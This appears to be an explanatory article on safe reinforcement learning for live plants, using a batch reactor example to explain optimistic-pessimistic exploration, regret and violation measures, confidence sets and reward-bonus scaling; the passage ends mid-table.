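# Safe online exploration with optimism about reward and pessimism about constraints

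## What problem does a controller face when it learns on a live plant?

Safe online exploration is the study of how a controller can improve a running process by trial and error while keeping temperature, pressure and other limited quantities within their limits. Much of the work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions. The program usually has to try many actions, some of them bad, before it finds the good ones. A bad trial is harmless in a simulator, but in a chemical plant it can spoil a batch or damage the vessel.

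One family of algorithms handles this problem by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about constraints. Such an algorithm scores each option by the best reward consistent with the data, which leads it to try uncertain options. It also judges each option by the worst constraint value consistent with the data, which leads it to avoid options that might be unsafe. Both estimates require a confidence set, which is a set of models or function values that contains the truth with a stated probability, given the data so far.

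### The running example: a batch reactor

A batch reactor is a stirred vessel that operators fill, run for some hours and empty. Fluid in a surrounding jacket controls the temperature of the contents. In this invented example, a hotter jacket raises both the yield and the peak temperature, which must not exceed 180 °C. The plant has a long record at a jacket set-point of 120 °C, where the peak is 165 °C. The controller chooses one set-point for each batch.

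Published reactor studies have the same structure. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) uses a jacket-cooled reactor in which the desired product can react further to form a by-product, and the reaction temperature has to stay within a fixed range. In *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026), the aim is to finish each batch as fast as possible, and the limits on temperature and cooling capacity determine the most economical way to run the reactor. The best setting therefore tends to lie close to a limit, where a careless trial does harm.

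The table shows the example reactor's true behaviour, which is unknown to the controller, beside the bounds the controller might have after a series of batches at 120 °C. The bounds are wider at temperatures further from 120 °C.

| Jacket set-point | True mean yield | True mean peak | Upper bound on yield | Bounds on peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 70% | 165 °C | 71% | 164–166 °C |
| 125 °C | 74% | 170 °C | 77% | 166–175 °C |
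| 130 °C | 78% | 176 °C | 83% | 167–186 °C |
| 135 °C | 81% | 184 °C | 88% | 168–197 °C |
| 140 °C | 83% | 195 °C | 92% | 169–208 °C |

The best permitted setting is 130 °C, but a controller that runs only settings that already have data will stay at 120 °C. More batches there will refine its estimate of the yield at 120 °C but won't reveal that the yield at 130 °C is eight percentage points higher.

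An ordinary optimistic controller next runs the setting with the highest upper bound on yield. That setting is 140 °C, with an upper bound of 92%, because it is farthest from the data. The reactor then peaks at 195 °C, which is over the limit. Adding the limit to the controller does not help if the controller is also optimistic about the peak temperature. The lower bound on the peak at 140 °C is 169 °C, which is within the limit, so the controller still accepts the setting.

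In simulated reactors, exploration without a pessimistic test has crossed safety limits. *ECCBO* (2024) tested ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one, on the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem. The method often tried forbidden set-points and operated far beyond safe limits until the next update. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) used a reactor based on a real accident, in which a second, strongly heat-releasing reaction becomes significant at 480 K (207 °C). The researchers trained deep deterministic policy gradient, a common neural network method that explores by adding random noise to its actions, for 50 episodes. It crossed the limit once in one training run and nine times in another.

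A controller that started from a known linear control law and added no random noise never crossed the limit. It also learned little, as its average cost over ten test episodes fell only from 94.3 to 92.2, though the noisy method's cost was still above 600 after training. These are single runs, so they don't give a reliable violation rate. Violating constraints also doesn't necessarily improve performance. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the best of the directly trained controllers took longer per batch than the baseline recipe and violated more constraints.

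### The rule

The optimistic-pessimistic algorithms share one rule: maximise the upper reward bound over the options whose upper cost bound is below the threshold. "Cost" here means whatever quantity the constraint limits, such as the peak temperature. In symbols, on trial k the controller picks

xₖ = argmax f⁺(x) over all x with g⁺(x) ≤ τ,

where f⁺ is the upper bound on reward, g⁺ the upper bound on cost and τ the threshold.

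In the table, only 120 °C and 125 °C pass the test, since every other setting has an upper peak bound above 180 °C. The controller runs 125 °C because it has the higher yield bound of the two. Those batches also give information about the neighbouring settings. If they narrow the peak bounds at 130 °C to 173–179 °C, that setting passes too, and the controller runs it next because it now has the highest yield bound of the passing settings. The true mean peak at 135 °C is 184 °C, so the upper bound there can never fall below 180 °C while the bounds remain correct. The controller therefore settles at 130 °C without trying anything hotter.

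*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gives an early version of the rule for problems in which reward and cost depend linearly on the action. Its algorithm first tries random actions from a small safe set, then applies the rule. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) applies the rule from the first round. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends it to sequences of decisions in an algorithm called OptPess-LP.

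### Regret and violation

Choosing one set-point per batch is a bandit problem. A bandit is a learning problem in which the immediate result of each choice is all that counts, and no choice alters later ones. Write f(x) for the mean reward of option x and g(x) for its mean cost; each trial returns both with some noise. Regret is the total reward lost over K trials against the best option that respects the constraint, x⋆:

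Regret(K) = Σₖ [f(x⋆) − f(xₖ)].

Violation is the amount by which the constrained quantity exceeds its threshold, summed over the learning period:

Violation(K) = Σₖ max{0, g(xₖ) − τ}.

A controller that stays at 120 °C has zero violation, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of batches and reaches 800 percentage points of yield after 100. A single batch at 140 °C has a regret of minus five points, because it yields more than any permitted setting, and a violation of 15 °C. A low regret figure is therefore of little use without the violation figure.

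If the controller can change the jacket setting every ten minutes, the bandit model no longer fits, because early heating consumes reactant and stores heat, which changes the effect of later settings. The usual replacement is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the learner makes a sequence of decisions to maximise reward while keeping one or more costs below thresholds. A CMDP consists of states (here the temperature and the remaining reactant), actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward, a cost and a threshold. One batch is an episode of H steps. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state at each step.

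Let R(π) and C(π) be the expected total reward and expected total cost of an episode under policy π, and let π⋆ be the policy with the highest R(π) among those with C(π) ≤ τ. Over K episodes,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [R(π⋆) − R(πₖ)] and Violation(K) = Σₖ max{0, C(πₖ) − τ}.

When Liu and colleagues study learning without a known safe policy, they sum the differences before taking the positive part, so a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. Two batches that peak at 190 °C and 170 °C would then have a violation of zero, whereas the formula above gives 10 °C because it takes the positive part of each difference first. For learners that start with a safe policy, they set a stricter requirement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode satisfies C(πₖ) ≤ τ. Here δ is the permitted probability that a confidence set fails to contain the truth at any time during the run.

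They also list five earlier algorithms that are optimistic but not correspondingly pessimistic about cost. Their proven bounds on regret and violation grow with the square root of K, the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes double the bounds. The average violation per episode shrinks, which may be enough for a limit on energy use, but the early episodes are the most dangerous for a reactor.

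### Why the first batch needs a known safe setting

Before the first trial, the controller has only prior knowledge to go on. Unless that knowledge shows some set-point to be safe, any set-point it tries first could take the reactor above 180 °C, so no algorithm can guarantee zero violations from the first trial. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for this reason. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, name an initial safe set as a key assumption of safe Bayesian optimisation. Their example of where engineers need this method is a reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical threshold. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, tolerates violations during the search and requires only the final setting to respect the limits.

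The usual starting point is a baseline policy: a policy known before learning to respect the constraints, though it may earn little reward. In the reactor it is the 120 °C set-point. The baseline margin d is the distance between the baseline's constraint value and the threshold, here 180 − 165 = 15 °C. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, do not require the exact cost of the baseline. An upper limit βᵢ on each of its expected costs is enough, and with thresholds αᵢ the margin is the smallest of the gaps:

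d = minᵢ (αᵢ − βᵢ).

The margin determines how much uncertainty the controller can tolerate. If the baseline had peaked at 176 °C with the same uncertainty widths, the upper bound one step hotter would have been 186 °C, and the controller could not have moved. If the operators know that the baseline is safe but not by how much, the learner can first run it for a while to estimate the margin, as Pacchiano and colleagues show.

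A learner can also find a safe start without operating records. Amani and colleagues use a known limit on the size of the unknown parameters, and their learner begins with the actions that would be safe for every parameter vector within that limit. A reactor engineer could do something similar. If a jacket at 20 °C leaves the contents at 20 °C, and the peak rises by at most 2.5 °C for each further degree, then every set-point up to 84 °C is known to be safe before any batch has run. This is far more restrictive than the 120 °C baseline, and the 2.5 °C limit can be hard to justify for a reaction that releases a lot of heat.

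Besides a safe start, the controller needs the settings to be related, so that batches at one setting give information about the next. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that when a bandit's options are unrelated, the only way to learn whether an option stays within the limit is to try it, which may itself break the limit. Neighbouring jacket temperatures are related because the reactor responds gradually, but batches with one catalyst may give no information about another.

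### Four kinds of constraint

The strength of a zero-violation guarantee depends on how the constraint is defined. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, which holds on average, from hard safety, which holds at every time step. Process plants typically need hard safety, both while the controller learns and afterward. Standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety for the finished policy.

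*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out the common constraint formulas, and the table shows the four that matter for the reactor. There, c(sₕ, aₕ) is the mean cost of taking action aₕ in state sₕ at step h, and yₕ is the actual temperature.

| Constraint | Condition | Meaning in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost per episode | E[Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ τ | A limit on the sum over a batch, averaged over many batches |
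| Expected cost per decision | E[c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ τ for every h | A limit on the temperature at each time, averaged over many batches |
| Cost at every step | c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ τ at every step reached | A limit on the mean temperature for the conditions this batch is in |
| Realised peak | maxₕ yₕ ≤ τ | A limit on the highest temperature this batch reaches |

Suppose the six hourly temperatures in a batch are 150, 160, 170, 190, 175 and 155 °C. Their total is 1,000 and their average is about 167 °C, so the batch meets a limit of 180 °C on the average, or equivalently 1,080 on the total. However, the fourth reading is 10 °C over the safety limit of 180 °C.

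Limiting the expected cost of each decision stops cool hours from offsetting hot ones, but cool batches can still offset hot ones. If half of all batches are at 190 °C in the fourth hour and half are at 160 °C, the expected temperature is 175 °C, which satisfies the constraint even though half the batches are too hot. Some algorithms use this deliberately. Zuo and Stradi analyse one that chooses at random, before each episode, between an uncertain new policy and the baseline. In the reactor, if a new setting had an upper peak bound of 210 °C, the algorithm would have to choose the baseline with probability at least (210 − 180)/(210 − 165) = 2/3. The expected peak is then at most 180 °C, but one batch in three runs at a setting that might reach 210 °C.

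*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely damage can vary between episodes when only its expected value is limited. At each step, an agent either goes left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or goes right, which ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c). With a limit of five units, that probability is 5/6, and the chance of more than five units of damage in an episode is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three. If the limit must hold with certainty, the best policy goes left exactly five times.

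A constraint on the cost at every step rules out both kinds of averaging. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) measure its violation by adding the positive excesses over all steps and episodes, so a cool step cannot offset a hot one. However, each excess is still based on the mean cost, and real batches vary around that mean. If peak temperatures at the 130 °C set-point are normally distributed with mean 176 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, the mean is below the 180 °C limit, but about 9% of batches exceed it.

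For the realised peak, the usual requirement is that the temperature stay within the limit for the whole batch with probability at least 1 − ε. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limiting an expected total cost is not equivalent to this requirement, although it can imply it if the cost is chosen suitably. For example, the cost can be the number of minutes above 180 °C. The probability of at least one hot minute cannot exceed the expected number of hot minutes, so holding that number to 0.01 per batch keeps at least 99% of batches within the temperature limit. But a plant can meet the 99% target and still exceed 0.01 expected hot minutes. If 1% of batches overheat for 20 minutes each, the expected number is 0.2, twenty times what is allowed. A learner that limits the expected number would reject this way of running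 the plant and lose yield that the probability requirement permits.

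## How are the confidence sets built?

To compute bounds like those in the reactor table, a controller starts from an estimate, such as the average peak temperature at a set-point. It then adds and subtracts a half-width large enough to cover the error that noise could have caused. The optimistic-pessimistic rule is safe only if none of these bounds fails at any set-point during the whole run. If ℓₖ(x) and uₖ(x) are the lower and upper bounds on the mean cost g(x) before trial k, the requirement is

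P[ℓₖ(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ uₖ(x) for all x and all k] ≥ 1 − δ.

Ordinary error bars promise much less. They cover one setting, chosen in advance, after a number of trials that was also fixed in advance.

### Why the bounds must hold everywhere and at all times

Suppose a controller has 100 candidate settings, and the interval for each has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average, five intervals are wrong at any moment. The controller favours settings with high yields rather than choosing at random. High yields come from hot settings, and a hot setting passes the 180 °C test most easily when the upper bound on its temperature is too low.

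The controller's choices also distort the data. Suppose the first batch at 125 °C peaks at 176 °C, although the mean peak at that setting is 170 °C. The controller may never try that setting again, in which case its average there stays six degrees too high. After an unusually cool first batch, the controller would run more batches there, which would correct the average. The noise in the data is therefore no longer independent of where and how often the controller has sampled. This makes the textbook confidence ellipsoid for regression invalid, as *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) explains. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) list several earlier papers that overlooked the problem in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*.

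The simplest way to cover many statements together is a union bound. The probability that at least one of M statements fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so allowing each a failure probability of δ/M keeps the total at most δ. Half-widths usually depend on the logarithm of 1/δ, so even a very large M widens the intervals only modestly.

### Counting visits in a table

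When a process has a finite number of states and actions, the controller can keep a separate average for each combination. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the half-width. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the average is more than w away from the true mean with probability at most 2exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to δ/M gives

w = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The measurements have to be independent, but the controller decides when to take them. One way to handle this is to imagine that the results for each combination are written on a stack of cards, shuffled before the run. The controller decides when to draw the next card but cannot change what is on it. If the interval is correct for every possible number of cards drawn, it is correct whatever the controller does.

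*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a CMDP with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes. Each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step can be visited up to K times, so M is SAHK for the costs alone. The half-width for a mean cost is √(2 ln(6SAHK/δ)/n), where n is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step.

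For a reactor with 20 states, 5 jacket actions, 24 steps and 1,000 batches, SAHK is 2.4 million. With δ = 0.01, even if all 1,000 batches take the same action in the same state at some step, the half-width there is 0.21, or 41 °C on a scale from 20 to 220 °C. Part of this width comes from a loose constant, since Hoeffding's inequality gives 20 °C for M = 2.4 million statements. It gives 10 °C for M = 1, so covering 2.4 million statements instead of one only doubles the width.

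The larger problem is that Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the measurements. It allows for noise that swings across all 200 °C, even if real readings scatter by 3 °C. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance instead. Bura and colleagues apply it to the probability p of moving from one state to another, with half-width

√( 4p̂(1 − p̂)L / n ) + 14L / (3n), where L = ln(2SAHK/δ)

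and p̂ is the observed frequency. The first term is small when the transition is rare, but the second does not depend on the variance and dominates when data are few. Take a transition to an overheated state with an observed frequency of 1%. After 1,000 visits in the 1,000-batch run, the Bernstein half-width is 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 from Hoeffding's inequality. In a run of 10,000 batches that all make the visit, the figures are 0.020 and 0.036.

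To combine the separate guarantees, Bura and colleagues allow a failure probability of 2δ for the transitions, 2δ for the costs and rewards, and δ for a condition on the visit counts. The combined guarantee therefore holds with probability 1 − 5δ, so a plant that needs 99% confidence must set δ to 0.002. Dividing the 1% failure probability by 5 adds only ln 5, or 1.6, to a logarithm that is already about 20.

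### An ellipsoid for linear models

Unlike a table, a linear model uses the similarity between neighbouring settings. It assumes that g(x) = xᵀθ, where x is a list of known features of the setting and θ is an unknown parameter vector. For the reactor, x = (1, z), where z is how far the setting is above 120 °C, in tens of degrees, and g(x) is the peak relative to 165 °C. θ then consists of an offset and a slope, and every batch gives information about both.

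From the readings y₁, …, yₙ the controller computes a regularised least-squares estimate:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ yₛxₛ, with V = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the positive number λ keeps V invertible at the cost of pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies the following inequality after every trial:

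‖θ − θ̂‖_V ≤ R √( 2 ln( det(V)^½ / (δ det(λI)^½) ) ) + √λ B.

The norm ‖v‖_V means √(vᵀVv), and B is an upper bound on the length of θ. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The parameter vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in the directions where the controller has plenty of data.

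The proof handles self-chosen data directly. Let εₛ be the noise in trial s and let Sₙ = Σₛ εₛxₛ. For any fixed vector u, consider

Mₙ(u) = exp( uᵀSₙ/R − ½ uᵀ(V − λI)u ).

This quantity starts at 1. The controller must fix xₛ before the noise εₛ arrives, so the expected value of Mₙ(u) never rises from one trial to the next, whatever rule the controller uses. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler whose bets are fair or worse. Averaging over vectors u drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ preserves this property and gives

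(det(λI)/det(V))^½ exp( ‖Sₙ‖²_{V⁻¹} / (2R²) ).

Ville's inequality states that a non-negative process of this kind, starting at 1, has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, if a gambler's wealth is such a process and starts at one euro, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 euros. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2025) describe the inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds for all times at once, in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*. Rearranging it gives the noise term of the ellipsoid, and the pull towards zero adds the remaining term, √λ B.

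No union bound over time is necessary, and none over settings either, because one ellipsoid covers every x. If r is the right-hand side of the ellipsoid inequality, the bounds at x are

xᵀθ̂ ± r √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Suppose the reactor has run ten batches at 120 °C and ten at 125 °C, with R = 3 °C, λ = 1, B = 15 and δ = 0.01. The noise term is 10.9 and the B term is 15, so r is 25.9. The half-width is about 7 °C at both tested set-points, 14 °C at 130 °C and 31 °C at 140 °C.

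Amani and colleagues use a simpler radius that does not require a determinant. With p features and feature vectors of length at most L, their noise term after n trials is R√(p ln((1 + nL²/λ)/δ)). In the example, this term is 12.9 instead of 10.9 because it has to hold for the least favourable placement of the data. They allow an action only if it meets the constraint for every θ in the ellipsoid, which is equivalent to checking the upper bound against the threshold.

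All of this depends on the response being linear. In the example reactor, the mean peak rises from 165 °C at a set-point of 120 °C to 170 °C at 125 °C. A straight line through these points predicts a peak of 185 °C at a set-point of 140 °C, but the true value is 195 °C. With 20 batches the interval is wide enough to include the true value, but with many more batches at 120 and 125 °C it would shrink around 185 °C and exclude it.

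### Gaussian processes: mean plus or minus β standard deviations

A Gaussian process allows for curved responses. Its main ingredient is a kernel κ(x, x′), a function that specifies how closely the values at two settings are related, usually more closely the nearer they are. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of past settings (here K no longer means the number of episodes), and κₙ(x) the list of kernel values between x and those settings. The estimate and its standard deviation are

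μ(x) = κₙ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = κ(x, x) − κₙ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹κₙ(x).

The confidence bounds are μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β is the width multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive a value of β that a controller can compute from its own data:

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

- B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, a number that measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that the kernel can represent.
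- R is the noise scale, defined as for the ellipsoid.
- λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. Users often set it to R², which makes R/√λ equal to 1.
- ln det(I + K/λ) measures how much the past trials have revealed about the function.
- δ is the permitted failure probability, as before.

The paper's compact version of this formula appears to lack a square root on the determinant, but the expanded version agrees with the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is the special case where the kernel is κ(x, x′) = xᵀx′. The ratio det(V)/det(λI) then equals det(I + K/λ), and the length of θ is the RKHS norm.

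The determinant term grows slowly when the controller repeats a setting. If the kernel gives the peak a prior standard deviation of 15 °C and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the term is ln(1 + 100 × 225/9), or 7.8, after 100 batches at one setting. Another 100 batches at an unrelated setting would add the same amount, and 100 at a neighbouring setting would add less.

The table shows what each ingredient contributes when R/√λ = 1.

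| B | ln det(I + K/λ) | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.000001 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.4 |

Making δ ten thousand times smaller widens the bounds by 24%. Doubling the assumed B widens them by 41%, because β rises by one for each unit added to B. If the Gaussian process predicts a mean peak of 175 °C at the 130 °C set-point, with σ = 0.5 °C, the upper bound is 178.7 °C in the first row of the table and 179.6 °C in the second. The setting therefore stays within the 180 °C limit even at a one-in-a-million failure probability. With B = 6, the bound is 180.2 °C and the setting fails. A plant therefore gains little by relaxing δ, while a wrong value of B can invalidate the guarantee however small δ is.

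Adding constraints increases β only slightly, for the same reason. If a controller needs bounds on temperature, pressure, cooling load and yield, a union bound gives each of the four functions δ/4, which raises β from 7.4 to 7.7 in the first row. Each function still needs its own B.

Fiedler and colleagues found that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. Using a constant voids the guarantee, and it led to unsafe trials in their simulations.

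### How much tighter can the bounds be?

The product βσ(x) is wasteful far from the data. There σ(x) is large because the controller has not explored, but the formula multiplies it by the noise term as well as by B. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the two sources of error. The prediction μ(x) is a weighted sum of past readings, with weights h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹κₙ(x). Noise can distort it only through those weights, which are close to zero far from the data. Their half-width is

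B √( σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖² ) + a noise term proportional to ‖h(x)‖ + a small grid correction.

The confidence bands cover all times because trial t gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²), and these probabilities sum to δ over infinitely many trials. They cover all settings through a union bound over a grid of points, plus a correction for the gaps between them. In simulations with up to 1,000 randomly placed measurements, these bands were narrower than those from the ellipsoid method in every case. In a simulated control task, the narrower bands also let the controller find a provably safe action from more of the starting states.

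However, Teutsch and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed, so their guarantee does not carry over directly to a controller that picks each set-point from past results, which depend on earlier noise. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, allow inputs to be chosen this way. They consider every function that fits the readings closely enough and has an RKHS norm of at most B, and their upper bound at x is the highest value any of these functions reaches there. They prove that this bound is always tighter than the earlier standard bounds for this setting.

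Other recent work relaxes the assumptions about noise. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues extend the ellipsoid to noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and to bounded noise whose variance is much smaller than its range suggests. Their bounds hold at all times and do not depend on the number of features. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) gives an ellipsoid for noise that is not independent across trials. Plants often have such noise, for example when consecutive batches use the same delivery of raw material.

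There is also a limit to what better proofs can achieve. If the settings are fixed in advance, a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials is enough for many kernels. Researchers had asked since 2021 whether the same could hold for self-chosen settings, where the determinant term can grow much faster, as a power of the number of trials. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, proved that it cannot hold for every kernel. They built a kernel and a rule for choosing inputs that uses past noise to push the estimate off course. At a point fixed before the run, the error exceeds a constant multiple of

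B + (R/√λ)√γₙ

standard deviations with probability at least 6/11, where γₙ is the largest value of ln det(I + K/λ) that any n inputs can produce. Whether the two most common families, the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, allow a smaller width is still open.

### Where does B come from?

For a function built from kernels, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢκ(x, xᵢ), the squared RKHS norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Other functions in the space are limits of such sums. The norm measures roughness. For example, if κ(x, x) = 1 and two settings have a kernel value of 0.9, the model predicts similar results at both. A function equal to 1 at both settings can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function equal to 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47.

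Data can show that B is too small but generally cannot show that it is large enough. The controller can compute the norm of the smoothest function through the measured points, and the true function's norm is at least that large. A sharp rise between two measured set-points, such as the start of a runaway reaction in a reactor, would increase the true norm without changing the data.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, write that typical prior engineering knowledge cannot at present yield an upper limit B on the norm, and they call the assumption of a known limit "a severe limitation". They propose basing safety on a maximum slope and a maximum noise level instead, since engineers can sometimes derive a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation. Newer bounds mostly keep the assumption. *Scalable Gaussian Process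 Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which develops faster computations for safe control, still requires B.

Two recent papers propose ways to estimate the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate it from data during safe optimisation and give statistical guarantees for the estimate. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, measure the function on finer and finer grids. They track how quickly the norm of the interpolating function levels off, then extrapolate to an upper limit. Their theory assumes the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it does not cover the squared exponential kernel.

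The method of Wenzel and colleagues also needs noise-free measurements, all at safe points. This is realistic when the function is an existing control law that a computer can evaluate anywhere. On a live reactor, however, the readings are noisy, and the controller needs B before it can determine which set-points are safe to measure.

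## Why does caution about limits call for extra optimism about reward?

Even with correct bounds, the optimistic-pessimistic rule can leave a controller stuck at a mediocre setting, because the pessimistic test keeps it from learning that a better one is safe. The usual remedy is to multiply the uncertainty term in the reward score by a constant, while leaving the cost bounds unchanged. The smaller the baseline margin, the larger this constant has to be.

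The mechanism is clearest in a linear bandit, where the reward f(x) and the cost g(x) are both linear in the features of the action x. The ellipsoid method then gives the bounds

f̂(x) ± βw(x) and ĝ(x) ± βw(x), with w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where f̂ and ĝ are the estimates and β is the radius of the ellipsoid. To keep the arithmetic simple, reward and cost both run from 0 to 1 and have equally noisy measurements, so they share one half-width.

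### How the pessimistic test can trap a controller

Without a constraint, the controller runs the action xₖ with the highest upper bound on reward. As long as the bounds hold,

f⁺(xₖ) ≥ f⁺(x⋆) ≥ f(x⋆).

The regret of that trial is therefore at most f⁺(xₖ) − f(xₖ), which cannot exceed 2βw(xₖ). Each trial also reduces the uncertainty about similar actions. With p features, the sum of w(xₖ) over K trials grows only about as fast as √(pK), so the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero.

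The pessimistic test means the first inequality is no longer guaranteed, because the controller now picks the best of the permitted actions and x⋆ may not be among them. The true cost of x⋆ is within the threshold τ, but its upper cost bound may not be. If its true cost equals τ, x⋆ fails the test for as long as any uncertainty about that cost remains. Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety".

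The optimum normally lies on the limit. When the set of actions is convex and the reward and constraint are linear, an optimum strictly inside the limit would still be the best action if the limit were removed. So whenever the limit affects the choice, the optimum lies on it.

Suppose the baseline x₀ earns 0.3 and its cost is 0.1 below the threshold. The best safe action, x⋆, earns 0.8 and has a cost exactly at the threshold. The controller also has precise estimates for a third action, which is safe and earns 0.6. In a reactor, the third action might be running the jacket slightly hotter, and x⋆ might be a faster feed that the operators have hardly tried.

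Suppose the half-width βw at x⋆ is 0.2 and noise has made the cost estimate there 0.2 too high. Along the line from x₀ to x⋆, the upper cost bound then rises from 0.1 below the threshold to 0.4 above it, so the controller may go only one-fifth of the way. The true reward at that point is 0.4 and the half-width is 0.04. Even if noise raises the reward estimate, the upper reward bound there is at most 0.48.

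The controller therefore chooses the third action, at 0.6. Running it gives no information about faster feeds, so the controller repeats it indefinitely and loses 0.2 per trial.

### The repair: a larger reward bonus

To prove that a larger bonus solves the problem, Pacchiano and colleagues compare the controller's choice with a mixture of the baseline and the optimum:

x_γ = (1 − γ)x₀ + γx⋆, with γ between 0 and 1.

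Let r₀ and r⋆ be the rewards of x₀ and x⋆, d the baseline margin and w the uncertainty at x⋆. In a simplified version of the proof, the controller knows the reward and cost of x₀ exactly, so only the change from the baseline is uncertain. The half-width at x_γ is then γβw.

**Cost.** The cost estimate at x⋆ is at most βw above the true cost, which is at most τ. The upper bound adds another βw, so g⁺(x⋆) ≤ τ + 2βw. The baseline's cost is τ − d, and on the line between the two actions

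g⁺(x_γ) ≤ τ − d + γ(d + 2βw).

The right-hand side is at most τ whenever γ ≤ d/(d + 2βw), so the mixture is certain to pass the test for any such γ.

**Reward.** Now multiply the reward bonus by a factor α. The reward estimate at x_γ is at most γβw below the truth, so the score of the mixture is at least

r₀ + γ(r⋆ − r₀) + (α − 1)γβw.

For this to reach r⋆, the extra bonus has to make up for the gain that the mixture gives away:

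(α − 1)γβw ≥ (1 − γ)(r⋆ − r₀).

With γ = d/(d + 2βw), the factor βw appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

α ≥ 1 + 2(r⋆ − r₀)/d.

The controller picks the permitted action with the highest score. The mixture is permitted and scores at least r⋆, so the controller's choice xₖ also scores at least r⋆. The regret of xₖ is therefore at most (α + 1)βw(xₖ), and total regret again grows roughly as √K. The controller never computes the mixture, which would require knowing x⋆.

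The margin matters because it limits how uncertain a permitted action can be. If x⋆ is very uncertain, the controller may move only about d/(2βw) of the way towards it, and the half-width there is about d/2 however large w is. When d is small, an ordinary bonus of d/2 cannot outweigh the missing gain of r⋆ − r₀, so the bonus has to be scaled up by the factor α.

In the example, the possible gain is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1, so α is 11. One-fifth of the way to x⋆, the bonus rises from 0.04 to 0.44. Even if the reward estimate there is 0.36, the lowest the bounds allow, the score is 0.80 and beats the third action. The controller runs the mixture, narrows the bounds and can then go further towards x⋆. The table shows how the factor changes, with βw fixed at 0.2.

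| Possible gain r⋆ − r₀ | Margin d | Guaranteed fraction of the way to x⋆ | Bonus factor α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1/5 | 11 |
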